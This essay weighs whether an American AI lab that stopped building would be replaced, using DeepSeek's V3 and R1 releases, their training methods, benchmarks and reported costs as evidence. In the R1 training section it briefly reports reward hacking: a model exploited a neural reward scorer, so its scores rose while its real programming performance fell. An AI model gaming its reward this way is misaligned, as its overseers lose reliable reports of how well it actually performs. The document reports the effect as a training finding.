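# DeepSeek's 2025 releases and what would happen if an American AI lab stopped building

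## What does it mean to ask what would happen if an AI lab stopped building?

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops large AI models. A handful of American labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date. Several of the people who run these labs say the technology could cause a catastrophe, but they continue to build it. They usually argue that somebody else would build it if they did not, so holding back would achieve little and might make matters worse.

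For years "somebody else" mostly meant another American company. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, which came close to the best American models at a low reported cost. Many people concluded that a Chinese developer would now fill any gap an American lab left.

### The replacement argument

The argument is older than DeepSeek and most of the labs. In a May 2015 email included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes much the same argument in the constitution it wrote for its model Claude. It calls its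 own existence "a calculated bet" and reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an essay by the philosopher Carlsmith on taking a job at the company, shows most clearly how much the case for building depends on this premise. Carlsmith holds that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not justify the risk of developing it with present knowledge, and that the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyway.

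Philosophers worked out the logic of this question by considering career choice. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient, who would have saved nine, so Sophie makes a difference of one life a week. The same reasoning applies to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she makes other people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide than it would have if it had hired someone else.

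When applied to a lab instead of Sophie, the argument becomes a claim about a baseline, which is what we would expect to happen if the lab had stopped building or never started. The lab's effect is the difference between the world with the lab and that baseline. By this measure, a lab that releases a dangerous model has done no harm if an equally dangerous one would have appeared the same week without it.

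Some readers will find that reasoning too forgiving, and even its proponents limit it. MacAskill does not extend it to working as a hit man. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which was founded partly on the idea of replaceability, later listed ignoring direct harm among the ways people misuse it. This objection is moral, and it is separate from the factual question of what would happen if a lab stopped building.

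There are factual objections too. According to 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often finds no suitable substitute and the role stays empty. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that comparing a worker with a single replacement is too simple, because the replacement leaves another job for someone else to fill, and so on. Similarly, a rival that takes over an absent lab's customers has to find engineers and chips to serve them, and may drop other work to do it.

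### What a baseline has to specify

The claim that "someone else would build it" leaves open who would replace the lab, how long the delay would be, how the replacement would behave, and how everyone else would react.

The replacement is whoever would do the absent lab's work, serve its customers or reach the capability it would have reached. These may be different companies. A rival could take on the customers within weeks, while nobody reaches the capability for a year. The replacement's nationality also matters. Soon after R1 appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that a single law can bind all the Western labs, but nothing comparable binds both American and Chinese labs.

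The delay depends on the lag, the number of months between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. One common measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score per model. A lag is worth having because people can use the time. Amodei's example was that if America were two years ahead of China, America could spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe.

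A replacement might also test its models less or guard them less well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk, rests on the worry that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Each frontier lab might believe that it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, as an article in Lawfare observes, but at most one lab can be more careful than all the others.

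How others would react is the hardest part to predict. Rivals may relax or speed up, governments may legislate, and the lab's employees will go somewhere else. Carlsmith feels worse about the present AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns in a footnote that one has to consider what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some critics think the company has drawn in too many of the people who work on safety. If they are right, imagining the world without those people will make Anthropic look more useful than it is.

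An example with invented numbers shows how much these details matter. A lab called Alder is about to build a system that has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Because safety research continues, each month of delay lowers the chance of disaster by a quarter of a percentage point, whoever builds the system. If *r* is the percentage risk the replacement would run by building today, and *d* is the delay in months, the risk without Alder is *r* − 0.25*d*. Alder's effect is 10 minus that figure, in percentage points.

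| What happens if Alder stops | *r* | *d* | Risk without Alder | Alder's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch, an equally careful lab, builds the system at once | 10% | 0 | 10% | None |
| Birch builds it a year later | 10% | 12 | 7% | Adds 3 points of risk |
| Cedar, a less careful lab, builds it four months later | 16% | 4 | 15% | Removes 5 points |
| Cedar turns out to have relied on copying Alder, and takes far longer alone | 16% | 28 | 9% | Adds 1 point |

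Alder does the same thing in every row, yet it looks harmless, harmful, useful and then harmful again. Cedar is six points riskier than Alder, and each month of waiting lowers the risk by a quarter of a point, so the break-even delay is 24 months. Alder's presence lowers the risk if Cedar would need less time than that, and raises it if Cedar would need more. Cedar might instead react to Alder's stopping by hiring its engineers, buying its chips and finishing at once, in which case Alder's presence had been lowering the risk by six points.

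The example leaves out the benefits of AI and assumes that every month of delay adds the same amount of safety, which is surely false because a month in which nobody does safety research adds none. Still, much of the disagreement about real labs is about which row they are in.

### One lab stops, all of them slow down, or a lab never existed

People often argue about three different baselines as though they were one.

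If a single American lab stops while the rest carry on, its nearest replacements are other American labs, which already have similar models, customers and chips. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's position that such a pause would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation that the moment requires. Fortune (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in February 2026 that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead. The company had just scrapped a pledge never to train a system without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Under the new policy, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong safety case or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It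 says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

In a joint slowdown, the leading American labs all reduce their pace together, so they no longer replace one another. The next developers in line are Chinese, and how far they lag behind matters much more. For a long time this case was theoretical. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it but, as Lawfare notes, no lab paused.

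By September 2026 the idea had entered ordinary politics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who had come to think they could not safely slow down alone and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

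People disagree about how many countries would have to take part. According to Quartz, Anthropic's stated conditions for a credible slowdown include participation by labs in multiple countries and a way for each to verify that the others have stopped. A pause on those terms would also cover Chinese labs, so the baseline would no longer include a Chinese lab replacing the American one. In the forum post *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, Abu Baker (2026) argues that the opening phase of a slowdown needs no such agreement, because Chinese models are far enough behind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could slow down for, say, a month without risking the American lead.

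The remaining baseline is a world in which a lab never existed. Working out what AI would look like if nobody had founded OpenAI, for example, requires deciding where its researchers would have worked, which of its discoveries others would have made, and when. The result may be of little use in predicting what would happen if the lab stopped today. A lab may have sped up its rivals for years by showing them what was possible, and they would keep that knowledge if it closed now.

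The two cases at issue here are one lab stopping and all the American labs slowing together, because these are the ones someone could still choose.

### How labs build models, and how others catch up

The evidence about both cases involves a few technical terms.

**Pretraining** is the first main stage in building a language model. The developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. This produces a general-purpose base model, which later training refines.

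**Reinforcement learning** comes next. The developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Labs use it to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples.

**Compute** is the processing power, from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. With more compute, a lab can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. A lab with good ideas can fall behind just because it has too few chips.

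**Export controls** are United States rules that restrict Chinese companies' ability to buy or access advanced chips. They are an attempt to change the baseline by lengthening the lag between American and Chinese labs. Amodei defended them to Schneider as a way for American labs to gain time for safety without having to race faster.

**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It saves the imitator some of the work of figuring out how to produce good answers, but someone has to build the stronger model first. Distilled models often pick up the original's mannerisms.

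**Open weights** are model parameters, the numbers that training produces, which a developer has published for anyone to download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall them, so if it stops building, its published models stay in circulation.

### Two rival claims about China

One claim is that a Chinese lab will soon build whatever American labs decline to build. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, describe the reasoning behind this claim and reject it. Before R1, at least four American companies seemed to be at the frontier and no Chinese company did. Then R1 matched o1, and many Americans inferred that China could at least catch up and that the United States had to race harder. That view has persisted. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, cites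 a Reuters report that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out any moratorium on AI development on the grounds that the country would lose its edge over China.

Amodei told Schneider in 2025 that this argument against slowing down was "absolutely correct", but his count of competitors limits how far it applies. He said that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier before DeepSeek, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. If one American lab stopped building, the other American labs would still be there to replace it. By September 2026, as Qi also reports, Amodei was calling on AI companies to slow down.

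The rival claim is that Chinese progress depends on American models and chips. Goldstein and Salib note that R1 matched only OpenAI's second-best model, since OpenAI had announced the stronger o3 a few weeks earlier. They also report OpenAI's allegation, for which the company had published no evidence, that DeepSeek distilled its model from GPT-4o. They write that if this were true, it would be doubtful whether leading Chinese labs could produce state-of-the-art models from scratch. Amodei thought DeepSeek's ability to stay near the frontier would depend on how many chips it could get.

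Both claims could be partly true. Chinese labs might be only a few months behind because American labs keep releasing models they can learn from. If so, today's lag wouldn't reliably indicate what would follow a joint slowdown, just as Cedar's four-month lag didn't reliably indicate how it would fare without Alder. This dependence would matter much less if only one lab stopped, because Chinese developers could keep learning from the other American models. A slowdown at American labs wouldn't reduce Chinese labs' supply of chips, though. A shortage of compute would limit how quickly Chinese labs could close the gap, but only while the shortage lasted.

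## What did DeepSeek release, and what did it cost?

DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 and R1 within a month of each other. V3 is a general-purpose model, and R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3's base model. DeepSeek released the weights of both and published long papers on how it trained them, so outsiders can check much of its account.

Most of the public attention came with R1, when Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, but the widely quoted cost of roughly $6 million is for V3. People took that figure to mean that DeepSeek had done for a few million dollars what cost American labs billions. If that were true, many companies could replace an American lab, so it matters what the money paid for.

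### How V3 saves computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word. An ordinary "dense" model uses all of its parameters on every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a design called a mixture of experts, which lets V3 use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token.

V3 passes each token through 61 layers. Each layer after the first three contains 256 small sub-networks, called "experts", plus one more that handles every token. The layer scores how well the token matches each of the 256 experts, sends it to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to better matches. The model therefore has the storage capacity of a very large network, but its arithmetic per token is closer to that of a network with 37 billion parameters.

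Spreading work across all the experts is difficult. If the layer keeps choosing the same few, the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler method, adding an adjustable number to each expert's score. It lowered that number after any training step in which the expert was overloaded and raised it when the expert was underused.

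V3 also saves memory. A model uses all the earlier tokens to generate the next one. To avoid repeating work, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in every layer, which takes up a lot of memory in a long conversation. V3 uses **multi-head latent attention**, which compresses the keys and values into one short list and expands them again for use. V3 has 128 attention heads (units that each process the earlier text separately) with 128 numbers apiece, so the standard method would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576, about 57 times fewer. This lowers the cost of running the model more than the cost of training it.

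DeepSeek also did most of V3's heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits can cover only a narrow range of values, so a single unusually large number can make every number scaled with it less accurate. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks, so that a large number affects only its own block, and regularly moved running totals into a 32-bit format. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

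Finally, V3 learned by **multi-token prediction**. At each point in a text, it had to predict the next two tokens instead of just one, which gets more learning out of the same text. DeepSeek trained a model of 229 billion parameters with and without this feature. With it, the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 44.5 to 53.7, but its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, slipped from 67.5 to 66.6. The finished V3 can also use the extra prediction to produce text about 1.8 times as fast, because that prediction is right 85% to 90% of the time.

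DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. With the experts spread over many machines, the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating, so the engineers wrote a scheduling system that does both at once. Much of this was careful engineering on existing ideas. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published a few days after R1 came out, Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" of the two releases, singling out its handling of stored keys and values and how far DeepSeek had pushed the mixture of experts.

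### How DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model

DeepSeek made two reasoning models from V3's base. The simpler one, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe giving the base model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a definite result or programming tasks with test cases, but no human-written worked solutions to imitate.

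For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did setting out the reasoning in the required format. The training method, called group relative policy optimization, then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here *r* is an answer's reward and *A* is its advantage, meaning how much better or worse it did than the group. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 each, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then shifts the model towards the correct answers, with limits on how far it can move in one step. The model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong.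 Instead of comparing answers within a group, an older method trains a second large model to predict how well each answer will score. Doing without that model saves a lot of compute.

Over 10,400 steps of this, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers and took the most common one. The model's answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent as it began to check and revise its own work, which nobody had directly trained it to do. But the base model's training data already included a great deal of mathematics and code, along with some web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models.

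R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and was poor at ordinary tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore made R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the V3 base on a few thousand examples of clear, conversational reasoning. Most of these began as R1-Zero's own correct answers, which V3 and human annotators then tidied up.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems again, with an added reward for sticking to one language.
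3. It had the resulting model answer a large set of problems, kept about 600,000 correct answers, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on all of them.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with general requests. For the general requests, other neural networks judged how helpful and harmless the answers were.

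The order matters because a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of a neural network that scores it. Guo and colleagues saw the scores rise while performance on programming problems fell, so they used such networks only in the final 400 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods, says this kind of reward becomes workable only after the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid.

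The extra stages did little for R1's mathematics. Its AIME score dropped from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0% after the first stage and ended at 79.8%, so most of its mathematical ability came from the V3 base and a fairly simple round of reinforcement learning. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 finished slightly below R1-Zero. The stages did make the model much better at everyday requests, raising its score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to such requests, from 24.7 to 87.6. Programming improved too.

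### How close the models came to American ones

Guo and colleagues compared DeepSeek's V3 and R1 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. The closest comparisons for V3 are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are also ordinary chat models, and the closest for R1 is o1. The scores are percentages, except for Codeforces, which uses a rating like those in chess.

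| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (competition programming) | 759 | 717 | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
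| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 16.0 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and competition programming, where DeepSeek could check answers automatically during training. It was a few points behind on science, eight points behind on code editing and far behind on factual recall. Similarly, V3 was far ahead of the other chat models on mathematics, but Claude did better on science and on repairing real software.

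DeepSeek ran most of these tests itself, but it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so a half-point difference between R1 and o1 isn't meaningful. Some outside evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A few days after R1's release, it shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in rankings adjusted for length and formatting.

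Guo and colleagues acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. They also reported that it was hardly better than V3 at software engineering, because the tests took too long to run at scale during training. Repairing software is closer to most paid programming work than competition problems are. A customer who lost access to o1 could have switched to R1 for hard mathematics and noticed little difference, but someone who had been using Claude for programming would probably have noticed the switch.

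### What the $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated V3's cost by multiplying the total hours its chips spent on the training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. It gave no cost for R1 when it released the model, but included one, calculated the same way, in the revised paper that *Nature* published in September 2025.

| Stage | H800 chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
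| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

R1's $294,000 is a cost on top of V3's, since R1 starts from V3's base. Together the two models come to about $5.9 million.

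This is what it would cost to repeat the final training runs if one already knew exactly what to do. DeepSeek states that V3's figure excludes earlier research and the small trial runs that tested designs and data. The figure also omits staff costs, and the table has no entry for any failed full-scale run. V3's fine-tuning used reasoning examples from an early R1 model, but the table doesn't include the cost of training that model. R1's total leaves out the experiments DeepSeek first ran on a smaller model with older chips.

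The research missing from the reported cost may well have cost more than the training runs themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether labs with less compute can compete, reports that most of the compute AI labs pay for goes to experiments. This is true even of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can learn from the leading labs' earlier work.

The $2 rent also doesn't show how much the chips cost to buy. Amodei estimated that the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly had would cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips in V3's training cluster alone would cost about $41 million. He concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs. The $6 million figure covers only DeepSeek's final training run, while the billions it is compared with are other companies' entire budgets.

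A newcomer trying to replace an American lab would also have to pay for the research and the chips. But DeepSeek already had both, so one more model of this kind cost it a few million dollars.

### Can anyone verify the figure?

Nobody outside DeepSeek has its training logs, but outsiders can check whether a model like V3 could have taken so little compute to train. In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, used V3's dimensions and the amount of training text to estimate that training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take about 2.5 million chip hours and cost $2.9 million. DeepSeek reported a similar 2.8 million hours, but a cost of $5.6 million. The costs differ mainly because Press assumed that a chip costs $10,000 a year, or a little over $1 an hour, while DeepSeek's figures work out to $2 an hour.

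The match is partly luck. Press assumed that V3 trained mostly on passages of about 32,000 tokens, but DeepSeek gives a maximum of 4,000 for pretraining. Correcting this lowers his estimate by more than a third. He also counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, while most researchers count two, which made his estimate lower than it would otherwise have been.

A cruder method avoids both problems. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, which is around a third of the H800's theoretical maximum for 16-bit arithmetic and plausible for a well-run cluster. The total also fits Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1, which includes the V3 base.

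All of these checks rely on DeepSeek's own count of the training tokens. V3's weights are public, so anyone can count its parameters, but as Amodei pointed out, nobody can verify how many tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as much text, training would have cost about $11 million. That is still cheap, so the argument does not depend much on whether DeepSeek's count was exactly right.

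Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the largest open-weight American model of the time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts its training at 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100, a better chip than the H800. That is 11 times V3's total and would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. Yet V3's base model beat Llama's on most of DeepSeek's tests, scoring 61.6 to Llama's 49.0 on one set of mathematics problems.

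Most of the difference probably comes from V3's mixture of experts. Llama is a dense model that uses all 405 billion parameters on each token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and the two were trained on similar amounts of text. Sanderson and colleagues warn that the chips differed and that V3 had other improvements. They prefer to estimate the benefit of a mixture of experts alone at about seven times, based on an earlier experiment that compared the two designs at equal compute per token.

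### Was the price what one should have expected?

Amodei argued that V3's cost was not unusual. His argument depends on the scaling curve, which shows how a model's performance improves as its developer spends more on training. Better methods and chips shift the curve, so the same performance costs less each year. He estimated that the cost falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the leading American ones of a year earlier should cost about a quarter as much as they did.

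But V3 was not quite that good. Amodei guessed that it was about two times lower on the curve, meaning that American labs could have made a model of its quality for half of what they spent on their own. Multiplying the two factors gives eight, so it would be "totally normal", in his words, for V3 to cost an eighth of what American labs had paid a year before.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and he was writing to defend export controls, which would look pointless if a Chinese lab could manage without many chips. Readers also can't check his conclusion, because he said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. V3 cost an eighth of $45 million, so it was exactly on his trend if Sonnet cost $45 million, and more expensive than the trend if Sonnet cost less.

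His two factors are guesses too. In 2020 his own team estimated that better algorithms shift the curve by only 1.68 times a year. He thought progress had sped up a lot since then, and the 2020 figure leaves out improvements in chips. He also allowed a full year between the models, although by his own dates their training was only seven to ten months apart. The table shows how much these choices matter if Sonnet cost $30 million.

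| Assumptions | Expected saving | Expected price of V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's: costs fall 4 times a year, one year apart, V3 2 times lower on the curve | 8 times | $3.8 million |
| The same, but 7 to 10 months apart | 4.5 to 6.3 times | $4.7 to $6.7 million |
| Amodei's, but V3 just as good as Sonnet | 4 times | $7.5 million |
| Amodei's, but costs fall only 1.68 times a year | 3.4 times | $8.9 million |

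DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million falls in the middle of this range. Amodei's claim that V3 was "on-trend at best" is too strong, since V3 was cheaper than expected on two of the four rows. But it was not extraordinarily cheap on any row, and the broader point that V3 did not transform the economics of AI holds up well.

Llama's cost is harder to explain with Amodei's account. Even a full year of progress at his rate would explain only a fourfold saving, and V3 was 11 times cheaper than Llama, which it mostly outperformed. Perhaps Meta was inefficient, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already found similar savings and kept them private. Amodei did say that every frontier lab regularly makes such discoveries, but outsiders couldn't confirm this. If the most efficient American labs publish nothing about their costs, any Chinese lab that does will look exceptional.

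Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times its estimate for R1. This assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute to teach it to reason. Even so, the writer thinks many claims about R1's low cost were overstated.

### How far behind did this put DeepSeek?

Amodei said DeepSeek had produced a model close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money. He got the number of months by comparing when DeepSeek trained V3 with when Anthropic trained Sonnet. He thought Sonnet was still clearly ahead on many tests, including practical programming, so by his reckoning the lag on those tasks was longer. On mathematics, V3 had already overtaken Sonnet. How soon DeepSeek could have replaced Anthropic therefore depends on the kind of work.

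R1 followed its American counterpart much faster, arriving only four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. Amodei attributed this to how new this kind of reinforcement learning was. Labs were still spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could afford to join in. He guessed that making R1 from V3 had been "very cheap", and the $294,000 cost that DeepSeek later published supports his guess. He expected this opportunity to end quickly as the leading labs raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

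Amodei found R1 much less interesting than V3 because R1 essentially reproduced what OpenAI had done. A commenter on *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls*, a forum post that excerpts his essay, objected that he never mentioned R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark considered more important than R1. The objection has some force, because R1-Zero showed that the basic recipe for a reasoning model is short, and DeepSeek published it. Still, OpenAI had already shown that this kind of training worked, so we can't tell from the $294,000 how long DeepSeek would have taken without o1.

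## How did the releases change estimates of who would replace an American lab?

R1's release in January 2025 surprised people who had expected no Chinese company to come near the frontier for years. If they had been right, another American company would have taken the place of a lab that stopped building, and a joint slowdown by American labs would have left no competitor close behind. That view was hard to defend after R1, but the people who gave it up disagreed about what to believe instead.

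### What people expected before R1

A forum post from later in 2025, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, collects predictions that turned out wrong. In about 2023, for example, the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy said there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". The post also includes a claim by the forum user Eva_B, in *The AGI Race Between the US and China Doesn't Exist* (2023), that China had neither the resources nor the interest to build ever larger language models in pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

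Eva_B argued that American labs that were speeding up for fear of China should stop, because censorship and a lack of advanced chips would hold Chinese companies back. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and China had been trying and failing to build its own cutting-edge chip industry since the 1990s. Nvidia still sold the H800 there, but that chip exchanges data with other chips slowly, and Eva_B thought this would stop Chinese companies from training models much larger than those of the time. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will never mention a forbidden subject, so Eva_B expected the Chinese government to shut down any model powerful enough to cause a scandal.

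DeepSeek got past both obstacles. It trained V3 on H800 chips, and according to Ben Thompson's newsletter Stratechery, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips. According to the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Disruption* (2025), DeepSeek's app would not answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. But anyone could alter the published weights to remove that restriction. The Chinese government did not shut the company down. In Froman's *DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction* (2025), a collection of comments by fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal describes strong nationalist pride and a China Daily article that called the release a historic moment.

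Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued more carefully, in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, that fears like Sam Altman's were overblown. Altman had warned the US Senate that regulation might slow American companies so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Chinese researchers told Toner and her colleagues that their country's language models were at least two or three years behind. The paper also compared China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably slow down if the leaders did.

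Their estimate of the lag may have been right in 2023, but it was a poor guide to 2025. The slipstream claim has held up better. It is about what Chinese labs would do if every lab ahead of them slowed down, and none had by January 2025, so R1's release could not refute it.

Other sceptics pointed to China's economy and politics. *China-AI forecasts*, a forum post from May 2024 or earlier, calls a meaningful Chinese challenge "very unlikely" without political reform. It argues that poorer countries can grow by adopting technology developed elsewhere, but that inventing new technology requires the rule of law and open competition.

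A commenter replied that China could follow without inventing much. The commenter argued that if an American lab built AGI in 2026, the method would leak, and China could gather its scattered chips into one project and have AGI within about a year. In the commenter's hypothetical figures, the American project uses 5% of America's AI compute and China has a tenth as much compute as America, so China would need about half of its own. R1 followed o1 in much the same way, but at a scale small enough that DeepSeek didn't need anyone else's chips.

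The pseudonymous essayist Gwern sketched what he called an "extreme bear case" in *The State of Chinese AI* (2024), two months before R1. He guessed that China had hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but in small lots, while a frontier model needed a single large cluster for three months or more. He thought Chinese labs copied Western results because investors and founders had too much to lose by trying anything bolder. In this scenario, China would keep catching up with old achievements but "somehow" always be six months behind, even if America lifted its sanctions.

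Gwern did not hold this view strongly, and R1 is imperfect evidence against it. He had underestimated how inventive a Chinese lab could be about efficiency. But he had also said that catching up with a model trained on few chips was easy, and R1 did arrive a few months after the American model it resembled. A commenter on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* similarly argued that V3 and R1 had not advanced the limit of what AI could do, although they might have lowered the cost of reaching it.

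Many people were already alarmed before the releases. In November 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, which called the evidence for this "threadbare". Even people who expected a strong Chinese lab would have struggled to predict that it would be DeepSeek. *DeepSeek: The View from China* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's own AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024.

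### The reactions of early 2025

Amodei saw DeepSeek as one new competitor for the leading American companies and concluded that export controls now mattered more. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that several American companies would have the chips, so he thought the future depended on whether China could get them too.

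If China could, the world would be "bipolar", with both countries having such systems. Amodei feared that China would then put more of its talent and money into military uses and might take a commanding lead. If China could not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, with only America and its allies having them. Because AI can help build better AI, even a temporary lead might become a lasting one.

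He was not very worried about DeepSeek's ability to get chips, because it reportedly had about 50,000, and a million would be 20 times as many. He argued that a company can hide $1 billion of purchases but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

Amodei defines his two worlds by country, so they are more useful for thinking about a joint slowdown than about one lab stopping. The American labs could slow down together and still be ahead in a unipolar world, but they would have little or no lead to give up in a bipolar one.

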